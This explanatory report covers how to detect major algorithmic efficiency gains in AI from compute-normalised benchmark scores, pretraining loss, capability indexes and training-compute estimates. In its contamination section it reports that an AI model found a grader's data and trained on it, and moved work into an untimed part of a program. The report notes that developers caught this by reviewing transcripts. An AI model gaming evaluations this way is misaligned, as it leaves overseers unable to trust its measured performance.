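# Using benchmark performance normalised by training compute to detect a major algorithmic efficiency improvement

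## What a jump in compute-normalised performance means

Compute-normalised performance measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs compared with what its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, would predict. Developers improve models by using more training compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. A record test score does not show how much each contributed. Adjusting the score for compute gives an estimate of the methods' contribution, and a sudden rise in that estimate would be a sign of a major improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

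A case from late 2026 shows why dividing by compute matters. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used figures from OpenAI to calculate that the prediction errors of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But their graph is plotted against release date, so it doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from larger training runs.

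### Training, compute and scaling laws

A large language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Pretraining loss is the average penalty per token for bad predictions on text kept out of training, so lower is better. The next stage, post-training, consists mainly of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief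 scientist Jakub Pachocki, attributes more to pretraining and says that later techniques mostly draw out abilities already latent in the pretrained model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so a developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the largest training runs probably use more than 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that the compute used in the largest runs is growing about fivefold a year. Counting operations instead of dollars means that cheaper or faster chips don't affect the comparison.

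In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters; the podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots. For compute, the formula is L = k × C^(−α), where L is loss, C is compute, and k and α are fitted constants. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Multiplying compute by ten reduces the loss by the same proportion whatever the starting point. If the first tenfold increase cuts the loss by 10% (a made-up figure), the next cuts the remaining loss by 10%. Equal proportional improvements therefore require equal multiples of compute, which is why analysts plot performance against the logarithm of compute, where every tenfold increase has the same width.

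The regularity has limits. Text is not fully predictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows where it is. Test scores are less regular than loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models the score on any one benchmark as an S-curve, which is flat while the test is far too hard for the models, steep in the middle, and flat again once they have nearly mastered it. To address this, the paper combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, which can keep rising after scores on individual tests have levelled off.

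### The efficiency multiplier and effective compute

Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes with the same methods and plots each model's performance against the logarithm of its training compute. The points lie near a rising curve. Training a model with more compute puts it further to the right along that curve. A better algorithm shifts the curve to the left, because each level of performance now takes less compute.

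One can read the gap between the curves in two directions, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses both. Measured horizontally, it is the saving in compute at a fixed level of capability. Measured vertically, it is the gain in capability at a fixed compute budget. The horizontal reading yields the efficiency multiplier A, the factor by which the older method would need more training compute to match the new model. Researchers also call it the compute-equivalent gain. Multiplying it by the compute actually used gives effective compute:

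E = A × C

Effective compute is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. *AI and Efficiency*, an early OpenAI analysis, compared the idea to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. It held performance constant at the level of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and looked for the training run that reached that level with the least compute. AlexNet took 3.1 teraflop/s-days, about 2.7e17 FLOP. By 2019, a model called EfficientNet needed 44 times less.

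Suppose a developer trains a model with 1e25 FLOP, and it gets a score that would take 6e25 FLOP with last year's methods. Then A = 6e25 / 1e25 = 6, and the model's effective compute, in last year's terms, is 6e25 FLOP.

Whether a sixfold gain is a jump depends on how much efficiency usually improves in a year. If it usually doubles, a sixfold gain over a year is three times the expected one and deserves attention. If it usually improves sixfold, which is about what Ho and colleagues estimated for recent years, the gain is normal. The time elapsed matters just as much, because a sixfold gain in three months would compound to 6^4, or roughly 1,300-fold, if that pace continued for a year.

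Compounding also makes it risky to infer a trend from a single comparison. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a rival company's model, and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that, as a trend, this would be an improvement of 5^12 a year, or more than 200 million-fold. The gap more plausibly reflects two companies using different methods at the same time.

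Effective compute E is the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth factors multiply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, that would raise effective compute ten- to thirtyfold a year. If a company's scores suddenly climb faster, either factor may be growing faster, and an estimate of C is needed to tell which.

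A is a remainder, though, so it includes anything that improves performance without adding to the counted compute. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress probably comes from better training data, and uses the term "software progress" instead. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can also raise A. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This looks like a gain of thirtyfold or more only because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Compute used after training, while a model works on an answer, can also raise a score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places one acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, when developers were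 increasing this inference compute and using more RL within the same few months. A high value of A therefore shows that something other than the counted training compute improved the result, but identifying the cause takes further evidence.

### A step, a faster rate or a steeper curve

An efficiency gain can show up in three patterns. The first is a one-off step, in which a discovery raises A abruptly and progress then continues at its old pace from the higher level. The second is a lasting speed-up, in which improvements arrive more often or are larger than before, so A keeps rising further above its old trend.

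The remaining pattern is a steeper scaling curve. So far the new curve has run parallel to the old one, which makes A the same at every scale. If the new curve is steeper, the horizontal gap widens as compute increases. With straight lines against log compute, a line s times as steep as the old one gives A = k × C^(s − 1), where k is a constant, so the multiplier grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function of compute and treats any single multiplier as the value of that function at one chosen scale. Its experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. According to the essay from Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 1e15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3e16, which are tiny runs by present standards. The experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP, so any estimate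 of how far the gap keeps widening beyond that is an extrapolation.

The patterns are hard to tell apart early on. In the invented figures below, ordinary progress triples A every year. Training runs grow tenfold in each of the first two years and then stop growing.

| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 (compute constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off step: an extra fourfold gain in year 1 | 1 | 12 | 36 | 108 |
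| Lasting faster rate: twelvefold every year | 1 | 12 | 144 | 1,728 |
| Steeper curve: an extra fourfold gain per tenfold increase in compute | 1 | 12 | 144 | 432 |

After one year, the value of A alone is not enough to tell a step, a faster rate and a steeper curve apart. The step diverges from the other two in the second year. The steeper curve looks like a faster rate for as long as training runs keep growing. The two can be distinguished only when the runs stop growing, or when somebody trains a model with the new method at the old scale.

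In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that if AI systems took over AI research, algorithms might improve much faster than anyone could build computing hardware, leaving compute roughly fixed by comparison. Gains that had depended on ever-larger runs would then shrink. A forecaster who mistook a steeper curve for a lasting faster rate would therefore overestimate how quickly algorithms could improve in this scenario.

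People already disagree about whether Anthropic's models show a single step or a faster rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single step at Mythos with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, but thinks that including the company's unreleased internal models rules this out. That argument is about capability over time, before any adjustment for compute, but the same ambiguity applies to A.

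### Why people want the warning

A large gain in efficiency lets groups with smaller budgets train highly capable models. If A = 6, a group with a sixth of the compute used for last year's leading training run can now match its result, provided that it learns the method. The essay from Epoch AI warns that soon after the best models become good enough to help novices develop biological weapons, the novices may have enough compute to train such models themselves.

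Rules that target training runs by size become less effective for the same reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that dangerous models may come to need less compute than the regulatory threshold, so regulators would have to lower it, and that developers could eventually train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that algorithmic gains spread quickly into practice because a developer can use a better training algorithm in the next pretraining run.

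Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 1e26 FLOP could miss some capable models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

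A lasting increase in the rate raises a different worry, that AI has begun to speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1%, with human labour and training compute held constant. Below that threshold, AI can still speed research up, but growth fades unless people keep adding researchers or hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress alone could plausibly produce faster and faster advances on a fixed stock of hardware. In that case, A would be the quantity to track, because the size of training runs would be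 a very poor measure of progress.

The concern is partly that institutions and safety research may not keep up with rapid capability gains. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it. Safety research may also be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that real-time indicators of rapid capability gains are lacking. It lists effective compute and compute multipliers among the things to track. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating the development of its successors.

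A faster rate could also come from more researchers, more compute for experiments or a run of good ideas, which weakens it as evidence of such a loop. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

To look for a jump, an analyst chooses a measure of performance, determines how much compute was used to train each model, and converts the two into an efficiency multiplier. The analyst then estimates how fast that multiplier usually grows and tests whether the new results depart from the trend by more than errors in the data could explain.

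## Choosing the measure of performance

An analyst looking for a jump in efficiency needs a measure that keeps changing as models improve. A given change in the measure should also represent roughly the same amount of improvement at every level, or a bend in the curve may come from the scale rather than the models. The main candidates are accuracy on a single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), an index that combines many benchmarks, and pretraining loss.

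### Accuracy on a single benchmark

Accuracy, the share of tasks that a model gets right, is easy to understand, and developers publish it with almost every release. But a benchmark is informative only in the steep middle of its S-curve, because better and worse models get the same score at the flat ends. The bottom end is the score from random guessing, which Epoch AI notes is 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions and often 0% elsewhere. The top end is near 100%, or somewhat lower if the answer key contains mistakes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both get 0% on it, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable.

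An algorithmic advance does not show up in a benchmark score if it arrives while models are at the benchmark's floor or ceiling. Someone watching a single benchmark could also mistake the steep part of its curve for an acceleration, even when progress is steady.

Even within the informative range, equal gains in accuracy do not correspond to equal gains in ability. On the curve that Epoch AI fits to ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, going from 50% to 60% takes a gain of about 2 points on Epoch's capability scale, while going from 89% to 99% takes about 12.

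Developers have been running out of tests on which their models still differ. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting some of its automated research tasks in the system card (the report that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Scores on those tasks were capped at 1, and recent models had become indistinguishable on them. Anthropic kept tasks with no maximum score, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible, but results on these depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) also reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

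Accuracy on one benchmark is good enough for comparing a few models of similar strength if they all score near the middle of its range. To measure a trend over several years, the analyst has to combine benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt at this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It borrows from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

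P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

P is a model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. If C equals D, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. The model should score higher if C is greater than D, and lower if C is smaller.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that midpoint. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while one with a capability of 150 should score 72% and 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark therefore separates closely matched models better, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve.

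Nobody observes C, D or α directly. The method infers them all together from the scores, relying on models that took more than one benchmark. Take an invented case with an easy test and a hard one, both with a slope of 0.1:

- An old model takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty.
- A middling model takes both. It scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 10 points below. The hard test must be 30 points harder than the easy one.
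- A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above it.

The new model is therefore 40 points more capable than the old one, although they have no test in common. The comparison depends entirely on the middling model. If that model did unusually badly on the hard test for a reason unrelated to its capability, the new model's score would come out too high. Real data contain many such links, so errors partly average out. The fit in the original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and minimised the squared prediction errors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks. Its Bayesian fit produces a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each model. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which excludes models whose scores are nearly all at a floor or a ceiling.

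The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties are doubled and all slopes are halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The uncertainty range for any other model is for its position relative to those two.

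A score of 150 therefore means nothing by itself. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that differences between scores are meaningful, and that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that the slope of a trend has no absolute meaning, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress, which is what someone looking for a jump needs. Other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched it, a five-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate.

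The equal spacing depends on scores following this particular S-curve. A different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Mistakes are most likely at the top of the scale, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks. Epoch AI also refits everything when new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. An analyst should therefore compare scores from a single edition of the index.

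On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a published range of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scores 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. These ranges overlap so much that the models' order is uncertain, and a gain of a point or two from one release to the next is not evidence of a jump.

A big advantage of the index for measuring compute-normalised performance is that its fit uses no information about training compute or release dates. If the fit assumed that models trained with more compute were more capable, the compute-normalised scores would partly reflect that assumption.

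The index's main simplification is to describe each model with a single number. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing predicted scores with real ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. So a highly specialised model can have a low index score and still be excellent in its field. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The original set leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

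### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic computes its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), using the same kind of formula but different data. The Mythos Preview system card describes a dataset of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic treats each configuration of a model as a separate entry, for example with and without step-by-step reasoning, and uses the highest-scoring configuration to track progress.

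Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores. The two use different benchmarks, and only a few shared tests and models connect the AECI's internal results to its external ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both indexes, but a one-point difference on one is not necessarily equal to a one-point difference on the other.

Even with the private benchmarks, hard tests are scarce. Most benchmarks in the AECI were below Mythos Preview's level, so its score had a large margin of error. Anthropic said it was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. To check whether the trend held up, Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks and refitted the index.

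Later scores show how small a difference the AECI can resolve. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic scored that model at 162.0, Claude Opus 5 at 160.7 and Claude Mythos 5 at 159.5. The range for Mythos 5.1 was 158.2 to 169.0, which includes the central estimates of the other two. Anthropic calculated these ranges by refitting the index 100 times, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The ranges therefore reflect much of the index's sensitivity to which of the collected benchmarks are included, but not the effect of benchmarks that Anthropic never collected.

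### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss requires no test questions. It is the average penalty per token for bad predictions, where the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token.

Suppose a text has three tokens, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A better model that raises the middle probability to 0.5 has a loss of 0.54. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers often call the loss "log-perplexity". The weaker model has a perplexity of about 2.2, which means it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

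Small differences in loss can be meaningful because loss is averaged over many tokens. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.876 to about 42%.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki gives two reasons for measuring performance by loss. The first is that loss has remained OpenAI's main measure of pretraining while other tests have had to be replaced. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and today's tests would be of little use for evaluating GPT-2. The second is that new abilities have appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test data, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. With a model at about 0.76, OpenAI began solving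 open problems in mathematics. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss.

That concession limits what the list can prove. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the account but asks how much of the correlation arises just because everything about the models was improving over the same years. To measure progress in pretraining, though, loss only has to respond to better methods, not predict particular abilities. It responds smoothly, without the plateaus of a single benchmark.

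Loss also isolates pretraining. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and describes it as an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A change in loss at constant pretraining compute therefore points to the architecture, the training data or the optimisation procedure. However, loss leaves out whatever happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in steps has greatly increased what models can do without reducing their perplexity.

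**Tokenizers.** Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tars explains in *Estonian makes LLMs work harder* that an Estonian sentence can have fewer characters than an English one and still produce more tokens, because the tokenizer's vocabulary contains fewer Estonian words and word parts. Two tokenizers can also produce different numbers of tokens from the same text. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. A model with a loss of 0.80 on the 250 tokens and a model with a loss of 1.00 on the 200 tokens both have a total penalty of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, although the second model's loss is 25% higher.

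The remedy is to divide by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = total penalty / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example score 0.29 bits per byte. The factor ln 2 only converts natural logarithms into bits. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it doesn't, part of the difference between those two models comes from a change in the unit of measurement.

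**Test data.** Bits per byte doesn't help if developers test on different texts, since some texts are easier to predict than others. OpenAI uses its internal code and Anthropic uses its own. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, explains that one can therefore compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. Comparing slopes still requires care, because a given improvement in a model may reduce the loss on one body of code more than on another. A company that adds more code to its training data may also lower its loss on code without improving its models as much in general.

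With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and obtained a loss of 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so this loss can be compared directly with those of OpenAI's models. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and said that comparisons between other companies might need to use bits per byte and different test sets.

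Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so the same fall in loss can represent different amounts of progress. Suppose a company's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.30, the avoidable loss falls from 0.50 to 0.46, a reduction of 8%. If the floor is 0.70, it falls from 0.10 to 0.06, a reduction of 40%. Any compute saving calculated from the fall therefore depends partly on the assumed floor. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small reduction represents a larger gain in intelligence. A real jump in efficiency near the floor could therefore look like a slowdown.

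### Where loss and the index disagree

In December 2026 Kaplan set the two measures side by side, using OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's internal index. IT之家 reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to this training. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

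*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses public scores and a different scale, puts the four OpenAI models in the same order as Anthropic does: 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.09 for GPT-4.5, 2.28 for o1 and 2.51 for o3. This is only partial confirmation that Anthropic's choice of benchmarks didn't produce the result, because Anthropic takes many of its scores for other companies' models from Epoch AI's data.

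Reasoning models brought one of the largest gains of the period, which an analyst tracking only loss would have missed. The gain would have shown up in the index, but an analyst relying on the index alone could easily have credited all of it to better training, when part of it came from using more inference compute.

The two measures sometimes agree. GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o on both, and neither is a reasoning model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Better pretraining usually improves both measures, while reinforcement learning improves only the index score.

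This blind spot is Kaplan's first objection to relying on loss alone. Another is that developers can change the measured loss by changing how they organise the training or format the test. IT之家 reports that Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. This concern is strongest where loss would be used to limit development, but it also applies to an outside analyst who depends on figures that companies choose to publish. Kaplan would use loss together with tests of the finished models, such as the ECI.

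Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this may suggest, since Pachocki lists the same blind spot among the measure's problems and proposes using perplexity with other measurements. They differ over where new abilities come from. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, a fall in loss is an early sign of abilities that will later raise the index. If reinforcement learning creates much of the ability, the index can jump without an earlier fall in loss. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 fits either view, because it shows how much the later training added to the scores but not whether the ability was already there after pretraining.

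### Contamination and training aimed at the test

Contamination occurs when test material gets into the training data. A model can then reproduce memorised answers, which raises its score without any gain in ability. Public benchmarks are vulnerable because people post and discuss the questions online. Contamination can also distort loss, even if the training data contains only a near copy of the test text. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI researchers, records their worry that a change that only improves memorisation will appear to make a model smarter if the test text resembles the training text.

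As a safeguard, OpenAI tests on its internal code, which it knows isn't on the internet. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot, so a drop in loss can't come from a change in the test. However, outsiders can't inspect the data, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that there isn't much of it.

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions is to search its training data for them, which only the developer can do. Outsiders can write new questions of similar difficulty after the model's training has ended and compare its scores on the old and new questions. If the model does much worse on the new questions, its training data probably included some of the old ones.

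With agents, a version of the problem can also occur during the test itself. In a forecasting task, Claude Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. In a task about speeding up the training of a language model, it moved the work into a part of the program that wasn't timed. Anthropic caught both by checking the transcripts. It excluded the runs that failed its checks, and people reviewed every run with a top score.

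A developer can also target a benchmark without leaked answers, by training a model on many tasks of the same type as those in the test. The model gets better at those tasks, but its score exaggerates its ability on other kinds of task. In a compute-normalised measure, this would look like an improvement in general efficiency.

When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the model did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest in training a small language model quickly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for similar tasks. The model remained below expert level on two tests that required more judgement, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual argument. This difference is evidence against a general leap, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic targeted the benchmark, since a real advance could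 also be confined to tasks with clear and frequent feedback.

A broad index dilutes the effect of developers targeting one benchmark, but not of targeting many at once. The index's formula also predicts each model's score on each test, so analysts can compare predicted and actual scores. If a model far exceeds the prediction on one famous benchmark but not on lesser-known tests of the same skill, targeting or contamination is a likely explanation. If the index gain disappears when the analyst removes one family of benchmarks, the gain was narrow, whatever its cause. Epoch AI runs some evaluations itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, because developers may publish only their most flattering scores.

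### Matching the measure to the advance

Loss is the most sensitive measure of an advance in pretraining, such as a better architecture or better data, if the test data and tokenizer stay the same. It works best for comparing models within one company. When loss is the measure, it should be normalised by pretraining compute alone.

Loss is nearly useless for detecting an advance in reinforcement learning, so the analyst needs an index of finished models' benchmark performance. The training compute should include compute used for reinforcement learning, or an increase in it will look like an efficiency improvement. The models should also use as similar an amount of inference compute as possible. Outsiders usually have to use an index for other advances too, because most developers don't publish their losses.

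An advance in one domain is easier to detect with an index for that domain, because a general index averages it with results from other domains. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined only cybersecurity tests and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering.

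With both loss and an index to hand, the analyst can narrow down the cause of a jump:

| Loss | Index | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Falls sharply | Rises sharply | Better pretraining, or simply more pretraining compute |
| Little change | Rises sharply | More or better reinforcement learning, more inference compute, or training aimed at the benchmarks |
| Falls sharply | Little change | Pretraining gains that later training has not yet brought out, saturated benchmarks, or a change in the loss test |

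## Establishing how much training compute was used

The efficiency multiplier A is effective compute divided by training compute, so if an analyst's estimate of a model's training compute is three times too high, A comes out at a third of its true value. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used to train it.

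### Counting the operations

For a language model, the usual formula is

C = 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting a token again each time it comes round. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of models, explains the 6. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes six.

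Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token, and it was trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI therefore estimates its training compute at 1.3e24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 1.4e25 FLOP, which is eleven times too high.

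### Counting chip time

If the developer hasn't disclosed the model's size, an analyst may still know something about the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For large runs, utilisation is typically 30–50%.

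GPT-4 is a good example because OpenAI never published its size. The news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.12e14 operations per second, and 95 days is 8.2e6 seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 33%, the result is

25,000 × 3.12e14 × 0.33 × 8.2e6 = 2.1e25 FLOP

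Epoch AI's estimate is also 2.1e25, with a 90% range from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25.

Sometimes even the chip count is unknown, and compute has to be estimated from spending. Mistral reportedly spent a little under 20 million euros on training Mistral Large. Assuming that an H100, a newer Nvidia chip, cost 1.90 euros per hour and ran at 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimated the training compute at 1.1e25 FLOP.

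### How large the errors are

When a developer discloses enough to use both methods, their estimates can be compared. For Llama 2 70B, the operation count gives 8.4e23 FLOP and the chip time gives 7.7e23, a difference of 9%. For Llama 3 70B, the operation count gives 6.3e24 and the chip time gives 9.8e24. These two estimates would agree if utilisation had been 28% rather than the 43% Epoch AI assumed when converting chip time to FLOP. Alternatively, some of the reported chip-hours may have gone on work that isn't in the token count, such as repeating part of a run after a crash. Epoch AI used the geometric mean of the two estimates, 7.9e24.

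Epoch AI prefers the operation count when it has the information, because the chip method usually requires a guess at utilisation. That guess alone adds little error, since the top of the usual range is only 1.7 times the bottom. The number format matters more, because chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. An H100, for example, is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one chip for one week, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Those missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

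Epoch AI grades its estimates by how wrong they could be. Each grade stands for a 90% range:

| Grade | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times either way | The developer reports the compute, or the only assumption is an ordinary one about utilisation |
| Likely | Within 10 times | An important detail is ambiguous, as with MedBERT |
| Speculative | Within about 31 times | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses |

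Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, although the range it calculated for that model is much narrower than 31-fold. The grades are coarse, so the calculation behind an important data point is worth looking up.

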